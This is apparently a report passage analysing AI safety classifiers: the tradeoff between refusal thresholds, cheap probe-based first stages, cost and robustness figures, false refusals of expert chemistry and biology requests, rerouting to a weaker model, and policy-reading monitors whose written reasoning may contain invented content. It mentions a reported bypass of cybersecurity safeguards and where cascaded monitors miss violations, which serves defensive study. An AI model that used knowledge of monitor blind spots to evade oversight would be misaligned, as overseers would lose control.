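Moving from the high to the medium threshold stops 72 more harmful requests and refuses 899 more harmless ones, or about 12 false refusals for each harmful request stopped. Moving from medium to low stops another 24, with about 375 false refusals for each. The low threshold is therefore better than the medium one only if a missed violation is more than about 375 times as bad as a false refusal.

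### A cheap first stage

The 2025 classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Nearly all of this came from processing the input, because the average request had about 19,300 tokens, including the earlier conversation, while the average answer had about 600.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This made the system more robust but increased the compute needed for classification by half. They then added a first classifier that uses less compute, scores every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this design to a 2001 object detector whose first layer rejected most negative examples with little compute. The network filter with full inspection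 behind it works the same way.

The average-time formula also gives the average computing cost. Let the cost of running the expensive classifier on all traffic be 1. The first version of the cheap classifier cost about a third as much and passed on about 10% of traffic:

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

About 77% of this is the cost of the first stage, so making the second stage cheaper would have saved little. Cunningham and colleagues instead replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude produces anyway while writing its answer. They estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. With the probe, which passes on 5.5% of traffic, the formula gives

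0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is about an eighth of the previous cost, which agrees with the eightfold reduction that they report.

The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because they lead only to a second check. Out of a million requests, the probe would send 55,000 to the classifier that uses more compute, and the system would refuse about 500. The final score for those 55,000 combines the scores of the probe and the classifier, which works better than either score alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

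The second classifier cannot correct the first stage's misses, however, because it never examines an answer if the probe's score stays below the threshold throughout. Suppose the first stage misses 2% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 3% of those it receives. The system then misses 2% + 0.98 × 3% ≈ 4.9%, and would still miss 2% if the second stage were perfect. The network filter's first stage provably has no such misses, whereas Cunningham and colleagues could only set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

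### How the costs and errors changed

The table compares the four designs. A serious failure is an attack that produced detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| Design | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Ordinary requests refused | Serious failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
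| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, and that added compute fell from 23.7% to about 1%. The compute figures fit the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The refusal figures overstate the improvement, because the 0.38% comes from a different constitution and a different sample of traffic. In the table, which compares the designs more directly, refusals fall by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The last step raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050% in exchange for using less compute.

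The 0.05% figure comes from December 2025, when the new system scored a month of live traffic without affecting the answers. It includes every request the system would have refused, so the false refusal rate is lower if some of those requests were harmful.

The evidence on missed violations is weaker. At the first design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious failures on average, with about a 12% chance of at most one. The test questions and the rewards for attackers also changed between designs. The new system may well be the most robust, but one failure is too few to show by how much.

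### When the traffic changes

A proved bound applies to every input, while a measured error rate is an average over the inputs in the test. The 2025 classifiers' false refusals varied widely with the type of request:

| Harmless requests | Refused by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 0.38% |
| Exam questions in chemistry (MMLU) | 1.5% |
| Users' chats about chemistry | 3.4% |
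| Expert-level chemistry questions (GPQA) | 26% |

At a million ordinary requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.38% means 3,800 refusals. If 1% of the traffic changed to expert-level chemistry, the same classifier would refuse about 6,400 requests. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally refuse fewer of the chemistry questions at the same level of robustness, so better models may reduce this problem.

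The rate of missed violations can change even more, because attackers look for inputs that get through. A classifier that caught 95% of last month's attacks may catch far fewer of next month's. The network filter was guaranteed not to miss a match in any traffic, but a trained classifier has no such guarantee for either kind of error.

### Rerouting instead of refusing

A system can make false refusals less disruptive without making them rarer. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers cover much broader topics than those in the 2025 tests. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the system tells the user. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions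 in early data. Anthropic says businesses that use the model through their own software should set up the rerouting themselves.

Many harmless requests still get a useful answer this way, so it makes sense to block at a lower probability of harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model. The margin resembles a conservative approximation, but Anthropic acknowledges the classifiers still miss some harmful requests.

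Two updates moved the boundary in opposite directions. In June, after someone reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In biology, Fable 5's safeguards initially blocked almost all requests. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced rerouting of biology requests by about 85% in the company's own tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

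None of these figures is a false-refusal rate. The 5% includes justified rerouting and counts sessions, each of which may contain many requests. The 85% is a reduction from an unstated level. The announcements acknowledge that false refusals would frustrate users, but don't say how many users complained. The outside testers they describe, including bug bounty participants who spent over 1,000 hours on attacks, looked for missed violations. An average over all users also doesn't show which users are most affected. At launch, a novelist might never have triggered the classifiers, while a biologist would have triggered them almost every time.

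Anthropic wrote in August that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. The pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harm, according to *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (Crossmap News, 2026).

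Safety measures also take staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. These numbers cover much more than work on filters.

### Reading the policy at run time

If a monitor reads the policy with each request, an operator can change a rule by editing the text, without retraining the monitor. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of openly available models, takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and often starts with strict policies for a new model, then adjusts them as it learns about the risks.

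This flexibility takes more computation. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the computing power. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner examines in areas such as biology and self-harm. These classifiers are meant to catch nearly everything relevant, but, as with Anthropic's probe, whatever they miss is not examined further. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs while the model is answering, which avoids a delay, but the user may then read part of the answer before Safety Reasoner intervenes.

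A model given the policy can still reach a wrong verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results from a test in which a model had to judge each item correctly under several policies at once.

| Model | Items with every verdict correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% |
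| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss, larger version, without the extra training | 32.5% |

These scores understate the models' accuracy on single verdicts. With five policies per item and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right only 47% of the time. The scores also don't separate false refusals from missed violations, so an operator can't use them to choose a model for a task where one kind of error is much worse.

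OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering them for complex risks. Sharma and colleagues similarly found, using older models, that their trained classifiers refused fewer ordinary requests, caught more attacks and cost less to run than a larger model that read instructions each time.

The model's written reasoning can help an operator tell whether a wrong verdict came from an unclear rule or a misreading. But OpenAI warns that this reasoning may contain invented content, including statements that don't reflect the policy, so it doesn't prove that the model applied the rule as written.
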